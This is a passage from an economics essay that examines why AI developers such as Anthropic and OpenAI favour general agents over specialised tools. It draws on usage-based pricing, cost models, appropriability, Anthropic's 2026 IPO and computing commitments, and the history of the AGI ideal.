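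These splits don't show how much customers spend on agents, because a subscriber can run a coding agent on a monthly plan and a business that pays by use may only be sorting emails. But charging by use gives developers a reason to prefer agents. Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens. A chat answer that uses 2,000 tokens brings in two cents, while an agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again might use 500,000 tokens and bring in $5. Under a flat monthly fee, the same agent would raise the developer's costs without bringing in more revenue.

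An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes Anthropic's growth in similar terms, with more agents taking more steps and using more tokens on each task. He considers the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of their bills.

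### Coding agents

Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, widely available in May 2025. By July it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $200 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). The investment firm InterCapital puts the rate at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly an eighth of it.

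Coding matters to AI developers beyond the sales of their own coding tools, because other companies build coding products on the same models. Cursor, a programming tool that competes with Claude Code, used Anthropic's models while its revenue rose tenfold, to an annual rate of $500 million, between November 2024 and June 2025. At OpenAI, coding software was among the main sources of growth in August 2026, along with subscriptions and a new advertising business, according to Sina's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

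*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* points to the effort of spelling out a task as a reason to buy an agent rather than good advice. A lawyer whose car is making an odd noise finds it easier to describe the noise to a mechanic than to investigate the cause and tell the mechanic which bolts to turn. In the same way, a company can report a fault in its website and let an agent find the cause. This is a reason to buy a system that chooses its own steps, but a much weaker reason to buy a broad one, because the lawyer doesn't need the mechanic to have skills beyond car repair.

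Dependence on coding is also a commercial risk. The financial research firm PitchBook (2026) warns that Anthropic would suffer if coding stopped growing or if customers spread their spending across specialised tools.

### What people use the models for

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. More than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, and nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Programming accounted for only 4.2 per cent of messages.

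The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. People asked for information or advice in 49 per cent of them, and in 40 per cent they wanted the model to produce something, usually text that they would then use themselves. So most consumers in mid-2025 used ChatGPT to get advice and drafts, which makes it close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool. The sample leaves out business accounts, where the use of agents was growing fastest.

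The September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compared conversations in Anthropic's chat app with requests that business customers' software sent to its models. Coding made up 36 per cent of use in the app and 44 per cent of the software requests. Customers handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth in 77 per cent of the software requests, compared with about half of the app conversations.

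Handing over a task doesn't always mean using an agent, since it includes single requests, such as translating a page. Both studies are more than a year old and come from companies describing their own products. Still, they help to explain why developers moved towards delegation. Hundreds of millions of people wanted advice, and most of them got it for free. Businesses that wanted finished work paid the most for each unit of effort.

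### How widespread the demand is

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is quick growth for a survey of this kind, but nearly four in five firms still used no AI, including agents.

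More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Customers spending that much are also finding more uses for the same models. The article reports that by the third quarter of 2026, more than half of them were both building their own software on Claude and using at least one of Anthropic's ready-made applications, up from about 30 per cent in late 2025.

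It is less clear whether the customers profit. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This suggests that many companies are buying in the hope of a return they haven't yet seen, and their spending could fall quickly if that hope fades. Agents may still be useful where profits haven't changed, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to its own customers, and a new system may cost more than it saves for a year or two.

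For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations whether they wanted AI agents to automate tasks from their own jobs. The survey covered 844 tasks, and AI experts judged which of them agents could do. Workers favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. The researchers then matched the tasks with the products of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. About 41 per cent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate, and the start-ups neglected many tasks that workers wanted automated.

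Shao and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between supply and demand, but the mismatch seems mild. Workers were unenthusiastic about 54 per cent of the tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would probably have matched workers' wishes slightly less well. Workers also do not usually decide what their employer buys, and an employer may be willing to pay to automate a task that its staff enjoy.

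The survey's finding on independence is more awkward for developers of agents. Workers rated how much human involvement they wanted, from none to complete dependence on a person. In 45 per cent of occupations, the most common preference was for an equal partnership between the worker and the AI, which is rather different from giving a product an instruction and getting back the finished job.

### Whether the demand came first

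Developers decided to build general models before customers were paying much for them, which suggests that customer demand did not cause that decision. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, according to Daily Sabah. OpenAI worked on general models for years with very few customers before releasing ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022. Customers had not been asking for a single program that could write both poems and spreadsheets, though people have always been willing to pay someone else to do tedious work.

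Demand more plausibly shaped the coding agents. Programmers were already spending heavily on Cursor when Anthropic made Claude Code generally available, so Anthropic could see this demand and sell its own version. Daily Sabah notes that OpenAI turned towards developers and businesses after Anthropic had done well with them. But Anthropic had begun training its models for coding before most of those customers arrived, and Daily Sabah credits this early focus with attracting them, so AI developers seem to have both responded to demand and helped create it.

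Growth in spending by existing customers supports this. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900, even after counting those who had cut back or left. Anthropic's total revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, about 9/13 of the revenue, or 70 per cent, came from customers it had a year earlier.

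These customers seem to have found out what they wanted by using the product, as one would expect in a new market, although part of the increase may come from agents using more tokens for the same job. The order of events therefore fits the explanation that developers chose general models for other reasons and customers then favoured the ones that could act.

### The cost of one model and of many

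Once a general model exists, its developer has a strong reason to sell it in as many markets as possible. Suppose that a developer could enter *n* markets, such as contract review and hotel booking. A general model costs *F* to build, plus a small amount *c* to adapt it to each market. A specialised tool costs *s* for each market, including the data and the experts. If both would bring in the same revenue, the general model is cheaper when

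*F* + *nc* < *ns*, or *n* > *F* / (*s* − *c*).

In a hypothetical example where *F* is $5 billion, *c* is $10 million and *s* is $110 million, the general model is cheaper if the developer can enter more than 50 markets.

Revenue depends on appropriability, which is the share of a product's value to society that its maker can collect:

revenue = value to society × appropriability.

If the product is worth $1 billion to society in each market over its lifetime, and the maker can collect 20 per cent of that, each market brings in $200 million.

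| Markets | Profit from specialised tools | Profit from one general model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.8 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 50 | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 200 | $18 billion | $33 billion |

A general model has an even greater advantage in small markets. In a market that would bring in only $50 million, a specialised tool would lose $60 million, so no sensible company would build one. A general model would make $40 million there after the cost of adaptation, so 125 such markets would pay for the whole model. Much office work may be like this, made up of thousands of odd jobs for which nobody would fund a dedicated model.

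Specialised tools can be the better investment under different assumptions. A free public dataset might cut the cost of each tool from $110 million to $30 million, and the general model would then have to serve more than 250 markets to be cheaper. The Protein Data Bank lowered the cost of protein models in roughly this way.

A specialised tool can also be more profitable if it is much better at the job. After a developer has built a general model, the $5 billion is spent whatever it does next, so it can decide about each market separately. A specialised tool that brings in $200 million leaves $90 million after its costs. Adapting the general model leaves more only if it would bring in more than $100 million. If customers would pay less than half as much for the general model's work, for example because its forecasts are worse, the developer should build the tool.

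Running costs can eliminate the general model's advantage. Suppose that computing takes half the general model's revenue, while the specialised tool, like GraphCast, costs almost nothing to run. In a $200 million market, the general model then earns $100 million after running costs and $90 million after adaptation, the same as the specialised tool. It could never catch up by adding markets of this size, because each one adds the same profit either way and the general model still has to recover its $5 billion.

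Anthropic's accounts offer a rough check on the model. The Indian Express reports that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later. That spending nearly quadrupled while revenue grew fourteenfold, as one would expect if part of the cost is fixed and the company spreads it over more sales. But the figure combines training new models with running existing ones, so it doesn't show how large the fixed part is. A developer also incurs the fixed cost again with every new model, so one that has to retrain each year needs to earn $5 billion each year.

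Real markets also differ greatly in size, and coding seems to be by far the largest. If coding alone could pay for a general model, each additional market would only have to cover the cost of adapting the model to it. That would explain why a company that sells mainly to programmers also seeks banks and law firms as customers. Developers of specialised coding systems usually start from a general model, so somebody has to pay to train one even when the product is only for coding.

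The 20 per cent appropriability in these examples is probably generous. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, mostly because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. General models have no special protection against such competition. Technology analyst Mary Meeker's firm warned in a 2025 study, described by Silicon UK, that the business looked like selling a commodity while spending huge amounts of venture capital.

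Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. Those laboratories pay for the answers once and may then be able to sell much of the same ability at a lower price. Anthropic also made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, and Reuters calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

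If competition cut revenue from $200 million to $60 million per market, a general model would need 100 markets to cover its costs, while a specialised tool costing $110 million would lose money in every one. Lower AI prices therefore make breadth more important to a developer that wants to survive on sales, as long as running costs fall too.

A model doesn't have to act by itself to spread its fixed cost across many markets. A chat model that answers questions in 200 fields would do so just as well. The argument for agents therefore has to come from what customers will pay for finished work, because the cost of building models is only an argument for breadth.

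### Who gets the value of weather and protein models

Weather forecasts are worth far more than they cost to produce. In *300 Billion Served* (2009), Lazo, Morss and Demuth surveyed American households and estimated that they valued forecasts at about $286 per household per year. The total was $31.5 billion, compared with about $5 billion spent on producing the forecasts. Molina and Rudik, in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, estimated that forecast improvements since 2007 had reduced the cost of each major US hurricane by an average of $5 billion. Both estimates concern forecasting in general and mostly predate AI models, so they indicate how valuable forecasting is but don't measure Google's contribution.

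The makers collect very little of this. The National Hurricane Center's forecasts are free, and ECMWF opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts to the public in October 2025. DeepMind has given away GraphCast and is doing the same with its hurricane model. Google sells access to some of its weather models through its cloud business but doesn't publish the revenue. It may gain more indirectly, because better forecasts make Search and Maps more useful.

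A company would have trouble charging much more, because it would be competing with public agencies that charge nothing and its customers could easily pass a forecast on. A hurricane warning also does the most good when everybody hears it, so any price high enough to keep people out would destroy part of its value.

Once a predicted protein structure is in a public database, every laboratory in the world can use it, so nobody has to buy it twice. The value of AlphaFold is hard to express in dollars. Measuring its 200 million predicted structures in a laboratory at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, but that figure is nearly meaningless because nobody would have paid to measure most of them.

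Income from protein models tends to come later, when a company has a drug it can patent. In January 2024, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drugmakers paid a combined $82.5 million upfront and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the work reached agreed milestones. By comparison, Anthropic took in $82.5 million roughly every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 more than its predecessor, releasing the code only for non-commercial use, which keeps more of the commercial value within the group.

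Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a scientific tool is worth $5 billion to society but its maker can collect only 1 per cent of that, or $50 million, as revenue. If the tool costs $110 million to build, no company will build it for profit, although it is worth five times as much to society as the office product in the earlier example. If a public dataset cuts the cost to $40 million, the company earns a profit of $10 million. A developer that cares about revenue would still prefer the office product, at $200 million.

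This helps to explain why developers haven't built hundreds of GraphCasts, even though they could afford the computing. But the argument is about who can collect the value, and companies are evidently willing to build narrow AI when they can keep the proceeds. The models that choose which advertisements to show on Google and Facebook do a narrow job, and advertising still provides most of Alphabet's and Meta's revenue. Trading firms and banks also pay for models that do one thing.

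### The value of replacing labour

Some supporters of general agents argue that AlphaFold distracts from a much larger benefit. They think agents that could replace workers across many jobs would do more for human welfare, and even for health, than better medical AI alone, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. Heavy government spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced today's MRI scanners, because hospitals could not use them widely until other industries could, for example, liquefy helium in bulk to cool the magnets. A cure for Alzheimer's may likewise depend on better factories, cheaper trials and new equipment. A protein model can help with one step, while agents that do every kind of office and research work might speed up many steps at once.

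This is a serious argument, and it also applies to anyone who hopes to get the benefits of agents from a few scientific tools. But it has two weak points. The first is that an agent can replace a wage without creating value. Suppose an agent takes over a $60,000 job at a cost of $10,000. The employer saves $50,000. If the worker moves to another job and produces another $60,000 of value, society is $50,000 better off. If the worker finds nothing else to do, society has the same output as before and has spent $10,000 on computing, though the worker has more free time. The total wages of the jobs that agents could do are therefore a poor measure of their benefit.

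The comparison also understates the value of medical AI. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that a permanent 1 per cent reduction in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans. A set of specialised tools that contributed only slightly to such a reduction could still repay its cost many times over. The bottlenecks that limit medical AI would also limit general agents. An agent can write a clinical trial's paperwork in minutes, but the trial still can't produce results until patients' diseases have had time to progress.

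The supporters are probably right about the long run, provided agents become reliable at most kinds of work and robots can do the physical part. An economy with that much extra labour could work on every bottleneck. But that doesn't mean each job needs a general agent. Drexler's services, many of them limited agents, could also replace a good deal of labour, and the companies with the best-selling agents in 2026 still sell mostly to people who write software.

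A company can pursue this market without settling the argument. Employers already pay wages, so they can compare an agent's price with a salary and buy the agent this year if it saves them money. A medical discovery mainly benefits patients, often decades later, and few of them will ever be customers of the company that made the model. Anthropic's prospectus also measures the company's opportunity against paid work, and Mint reports that the prospectus values the work of the world's "knowledge workers" at $40 trillion a year.

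## Investor expectations and the size of the promised market

Investors need a market so large that even a small share of it would justify the price of the company, even though no AI company could collect the full $40 trillion a year. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it was valued at around $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That was about 43 times its revenue over the twelve months to September. Such a valuation is much easier to defend for a developer of general agents than for a maker of specialised tools. But the founders may have already chosen to build general agents before investors funded them.

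### From a share price to a market

People who buy shares are paying for profits that a company may earn years later. If they want a return of *r* a year and expect the company to mature in *T* years, the yearly revenue it needs by then is roughly

revenue = *V* × (1 + *r*)^*T* / (*k* × *m*),

where *V* is the valuation today, *k* is how many times its yearly profit a mature company is worth, and *m* is the share of revenue left as profit.

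Suppose investors want a return of 10 per cent a year for ten years, a mature company is worth 25 times its yearly profit, and a quarter of revenue is profit. A company valued at $1.5 trillion today would have to be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years. It would need a yearly profit of $156 billion and revenue of about $620 billion, nine times what Anthropic was taking in during the third quarter of 2026. Only a few companies, such as Walmart and Amazon, have revenue that high.

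The world spends very roughly $300 billion a year on cybersecurity, so no company could earn $620 billion a year from it. The same revenue would be nearly a third of the roughly $2 trillion the world spends on medicines, but only 1.6 per cent of a $40 trillion market.

Investors also have to allow for failure. If they give Anthropic a one-in-four chance of succeeding and expect it to be worth little otherwise, success has to be worth four times as much as if it were certain, which would take about $2.5 trillion in revenue. A riskier company therefore needs to describe a larger market.

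### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

A company's total addressable market is the largest yearly revenue or spending that its products could compete for. Anthropic did not give a figure under that name in its October filing, according to *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, about a third of the world's output.

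SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI models, claimed a market of $28.5 trillion before its share offering in June. It attributed most of this to AI and called the market the largest "actionable" one in human history. Most of SpaceX's revenue at the time came from businesses other than AI, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

Companies used to base their market estimates more closely on what customers already spend. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data, multiplied its number of potential customers by what each might pay. Airbnb's 2020 estimate of $3.4 trillion covered spending on short stays, long stays and experiences. Uber estimated its market at $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the mileage of every private car and public transport service on earth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Uber's revenue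 in 2024 was about $44 billion, less than 1 per cent of that estimate. Such figures are poor forecasts of sales, though companies don't present them as forecasts.

Anthropic's $30 trillion figure measures human work, not spending on software. In Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), the investor Alex Brunicki argues that if Claude writes code from start to finish in place of a person, its market is the labour market for that code.

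This reasoning favours agents as well as breadth. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $80,000 a year and spends $2,000 on her software. A program that advises her competes for the $2,000, or somewhat more if it makes her much faster, while an agent that can do her job competes for the $80,000. A developer that wants to count wages as its market therefore has to promise a system that does the work, in as many occupations as possible.

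In the filing, however, Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive and so expanding the $40 trillion. That expansion would be much smaller than the total; a 10 per cent increase, for example, would add $4 trillion a year. Anthropic also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that spending on AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. If the count starts in 2026, that averages $3.75 trillion a year.

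AI developers would keep only part of this gain. If they kept 20 per cent of $4 trillion as profit, they would make $800 billion a year between them. If they kept 2 per cent, the share Nordhaus estimated for past innovations, they would make $80 billion, about half of what Anthropic alone needs in the example above. The case for the valuation therefore depends at least as much on how well developers can resist competition as on the size of the market.

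The figure also grew before the filing appeared. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, The Wall Street Journal had expected the filing to give a number above $30 trillion for the work that AI models can do. The $40 trillion in the filing covers everything that knowledge workers do, apparently including work that no model can do yet.

### The computing commitments

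Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Its October IPO filing left the total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, with $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. Eight days later, a second amendment raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

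The period from 30 September 2026 to the end of 2030 is four and a quarter years, so the average is

$451.6 billion / 4.25 ≈ $106 billion a year.

The payments due total $70.7 billion in the first twelve months and average about $117 billion a year after that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and the cloud companies that resell its models. If computing took half of its revenue, slightly less than in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $213 billion to cover a computing bill of $106 billion. The table compares both sums with four markets, using round figures for the last two markets.

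| Market | Size per year | Computing bill as a share | Required revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work, as Anthropic counts it | $40 trillion | 0.27% | 0.5% |
| SpaceX's total | $28.5 trillion | 0.37% | 0.7% |
| Medicines | $2 trillion | 5.3% | 11% |
| Cybersecurity | $300 billion | 35% | 71% |

A company that sold only security software would need 71 per cent of its market to support these contracts. It would never sign them, because security models don't need that much computing, and neither do weather or protein models. Anthropic needs the computing only because it chose to build general models, so the commitments can't explain that choice.

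But these contracts do make the choice hard to reverse. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, and Mint's *Explained* describes a clause that requires it to pay for any shortfall. About $214 billion of the 2 November total is less binding, because it depends on conditions such as financing and permits or can be cancelled early, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). For example, a SpaceX deal worth up to $120.5 billion can be ended with 90 days' notice from March 2027. Even if all these less binding commitments fell due before 2031 and Anthropic got out of every one, it would still owe about $56 billion a year.

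A general-purpose product makes fixed computing costs less risky because the same computers can serve any customer. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If banks buy less, programmers or hospitals can use the capacity.

Suppose a company owes $100 billion a year and sells to a single market, which is equally likely to bring in $150 billion or $50 billion. It has a 50 per cent chance of falling $50 billion short. Now suppose it sells to ten markets, each equally likely to bring in $15 billion or $5 billion. The average revenue is the same. If the markets are independent, the company falls $30 billion or more short only if at least eight of them bring in the lower amount, which has about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

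Anthropic's markets are not independent. Much of its revenue comes from coding, and a competitor with a cheaper model could take customers from every industry at once. Selling to many industries protects the company much better against a slump in banking than against general disappointment with AI.

Anthropic also has to guess how much computing capacity it will need, because it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty" and said that such a wide range makes mistakes hard to avoid.

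### The share offering and the argument over the price

*Anthropic Aktie fährt Achterbahn* (Todorova, 2026) reports that investors wanted more than six times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's offering. Anthropic had proposed a price between $70 and $78 and settled on $83. The offering on 18 November raised a record $81.3 billion. An option for the banks to buy extra shares and a $26 billion private sale to business partners brought the total to $119.5 billion, the figure Dina (2026) gives in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

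The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the offer price. By 27 November they were back near $83, according to finanzen.at's *Yikes! Anthropic Stock Is Down 28%* (2026). Todorova points out that SpaceX's shares had taken about four weeks to fall below their offer price. The claim of $40 trillion was not enough to keep Anthropic's share price up, though a week of trading is little evidence about a market that may take decades to develop.

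Sceptics focus on the cost of computing. According to Infobae, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye recommends betting against the shares and thinks they are worth $59, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, sees no chance that Anthropic will achieve the growth investors have projected.

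Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that projection modest in many ways and offers to bet against anyone who thinks it impossible. He also points out that Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Optimists can also point to Anthropic's margins on sales. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar after the cost of running its models for customers, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced this to 66 cents. The median price target among 15 analysts was $137.50 a share, well above the market price.

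Neither figure includes the cost of training the next model. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in that period went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Much of that spending is ongoing because Anthropic has to keep replacing its models.

The two sides disagree less than their price targets suggest. At $59 a share, Anthropic would still be worth about $1.1 trillion, or 30 times its revenue over the previous year, so even an analyst who recommends betting against the company is assuming that its market will become very large.

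### Whether the money created the aim

DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence in 2010, four years before Google bought the company. OpenAI announced a similar aim in 2015, and Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. By then OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm to raise money from investors, because it expected its aim to require billions of dollars of computing, far more than donors were likely to give.

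Investors could still have decided which aims prospered, even if no laboratory changed its mind about what to build. Suppose that ten laboratories start with $10 million each, and only one of them wants to build a general system. In every later round, the nine specialised laboratories raise $10 million each, while the general one raises ten times as much as it did in the round before. The general laboratory then receives 53 per cent of the new money in the first of these rounds and 92 per cent in the second.

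Anthropic's history fits this account. In 2023, Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company while it was still selling very little, as one would expect if investor expectations were driving its growth. But Anthropic was already building general models, so the money expanded its work without changing its direction.

Unlike ordinary investors, Amazon and Google sell computing. This gave them another reason to prefer developers of large general models, who would buy more of it than a developer of protein models would. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent much of the money they invested on their cloud services. Amazon has since agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

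Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. Anthropic plans to lease chips and networking equipment from a new company that banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing with $63 billion. If Anthropic can't pay, the chipmaker Broadcom may have to cover up to about $43 billion of the lenders' losses, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Without such guarantees, a young company with few assets would probably have struggled to commit so much.

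Shareholders have little direct control over what Anthropic builds. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Amazon has neither votes nor a board seat. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business pressure.

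His promise is easier to keep while the company has plenty of cash. After the offering, Anthropic had access to more than $200 billion, including credit lines, which would cover over two years of its computing commitments even if it sold nothing. If sales disappointed for longer than that, it would have to ask investors for more money, and they could refuse.

### The AGI terms between Microsoft and OpenAI

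According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, its early agreement with Microsoft licensed only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to the resulting system. An investor that had pushed OpenAI towards AGI would probably not have agreed to this term, so Microsoft was apparently paying for the products OpenAI would make before then.

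The terms of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI changed as its investment grew. In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to tie AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. If the report is right, whether a system counted as AGI under the contract depended partly on how much money it could earn.

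Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft, which had begun with no claim on AGI, obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. It also gained the freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's investment seems to have had much more effect on who would benefit from AGI than on OpenAI's aim of building it.

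### Money for specialised science

Investors fund specialised science when they expect to own valuable results. Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025 and about $2 billion in 2026. Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, led the 2025 round, so at least one firm backed both general-purpose and specialised AI. Xaira Therapeutics, which David Baker co-founded to design drugs with AI, started in 2024 with more than $1 billion. EvolutionaryScale, which trains language models on protein sequences, raised $142 million the same year.

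These are large sums for young companies, but Anthropic's $119.5 billion is about 60 times Isomorphic's 2026 round. The comparison also somewhat overstates investment in specialised AI. Isomorphic and Xaira expect to make most of their money from drugs, so much of what they raise will pay for chemistry and trials.

A $2 trillion market is ample for a $2 billion investment. At 15 per cent a year, investors need that sum to grow to about $8 billion in ten years. A single drug can achieve that. Merck's cancer treatment Keytruda brought in more than $29 billion in 2024 alone. Investors want a possible return in proportion to the sum they invest, so a developer that asks for $100 billion has to describe a much larger market than one that asks for $2 billion. They don't require a $40 trillion market to fund AI at all.

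This makes it hard to move the money from general agents to specialised tools. Investing $119.5 billion in rounds the size of Isomorphic's would require about 60 companies, each with a problem that suits a specialised tool and a way to keep the proceeds from solving it. There are some such opportunities in drug design but far fewer in weather forecasting.

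## The ideal of general intelligence among researchers and founders

Investors helped laboratories that wanted to build general intelligence outgrow the others, but the founders had chosen that aim before most of the money arrived. Critics often call the aim an ideology. Here, an ideology means a goal that people hold before they have evidence of demand or profit, and partly regardless of that evidence. Such a goal can still be reasonable and profitable. To find out whether it influenced developers independently of money, we need to look at what people built when nobody was paying for general intelligence.

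### From general ambitions to narrow problems

AI researchers have aimed for general intelligence since the field began. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which took place the following year and gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This scientific claim was interesting whether or not anyone could make money from it.

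*Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013), a student essay that draws on histories of the field, describes how most researchers then moved away from this goal. Until the early 1970s they worked mainly on theoretical questions about intelligence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of this work, partly because of the Cold War and partly because the pioneers made very optimistic claims. Minsky later recalled that the agency then supported people rather than proposals.

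In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which pressured DARPA to fund research with a direct military purpose. Money moved to projects such as autonomous tanks and battle management systems. Minsky also blamed the decline of corporate laboratories and what he called "the entrepreneur bug", which led young scientists to file patents and start companies. By the end of the 1970s, many researchers had moved into subfields such as speech recognition and computer vision, which had commercial uses and so attracted funding and academic respect.

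Researchers also had to consider their reputations. When Nils Nilsson, later a leading figure in AI, interviewed for a job in 1961, a researcher warned him that neural networks were "premature" and that working on them could damage his standing. AAAI, the field's main scientific society, recalls in a 2025 report on the future of AI research that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much. Many people who worked on machine learning avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and emphasised statistics instead.

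According to Ahuja, most researchers had accepted by the end of the 1990s that an intelligent agent was anything that perceives its surroundings and acts to improve its chances of success. A program with a single job met this definition, which made narrow work easier to justify. Researchers could work on isolated problems in the hope that somebody would eventually combine the solutions into a general intelligence.

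Specialised programs lacked common sense, as McCarthy demonstrated with MYCIN, a medical program. He entered a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a foetus, and MYCIN accepted this. Its designers had given it expert knowledge about infections but no ordinary knowledge about people, and nobody knew a general way to supply such knowledge. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project started entering common-sense facts by hand in 1984 and was still doing so decades later.

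These decades come closest to testing how much the ideal of general intelligence could shape research on its own. McCarthy and Minsky never gave it up, but most researchers did narrow work when funders and colleagues rewarded it. The ideal alone was therefore too weak to determine what the field built, at least while it lacked both long-term funding and a working method.

### The return of general intelligence

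Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wanted to revive the original goal. In about 2002 he needed a title for a book of essays by like-minded researchers, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but few people had noticed. Goertzel's book came out in 2007, and an annual conference on AGI began the next year.

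Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter also proposed a definition of intelligence, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

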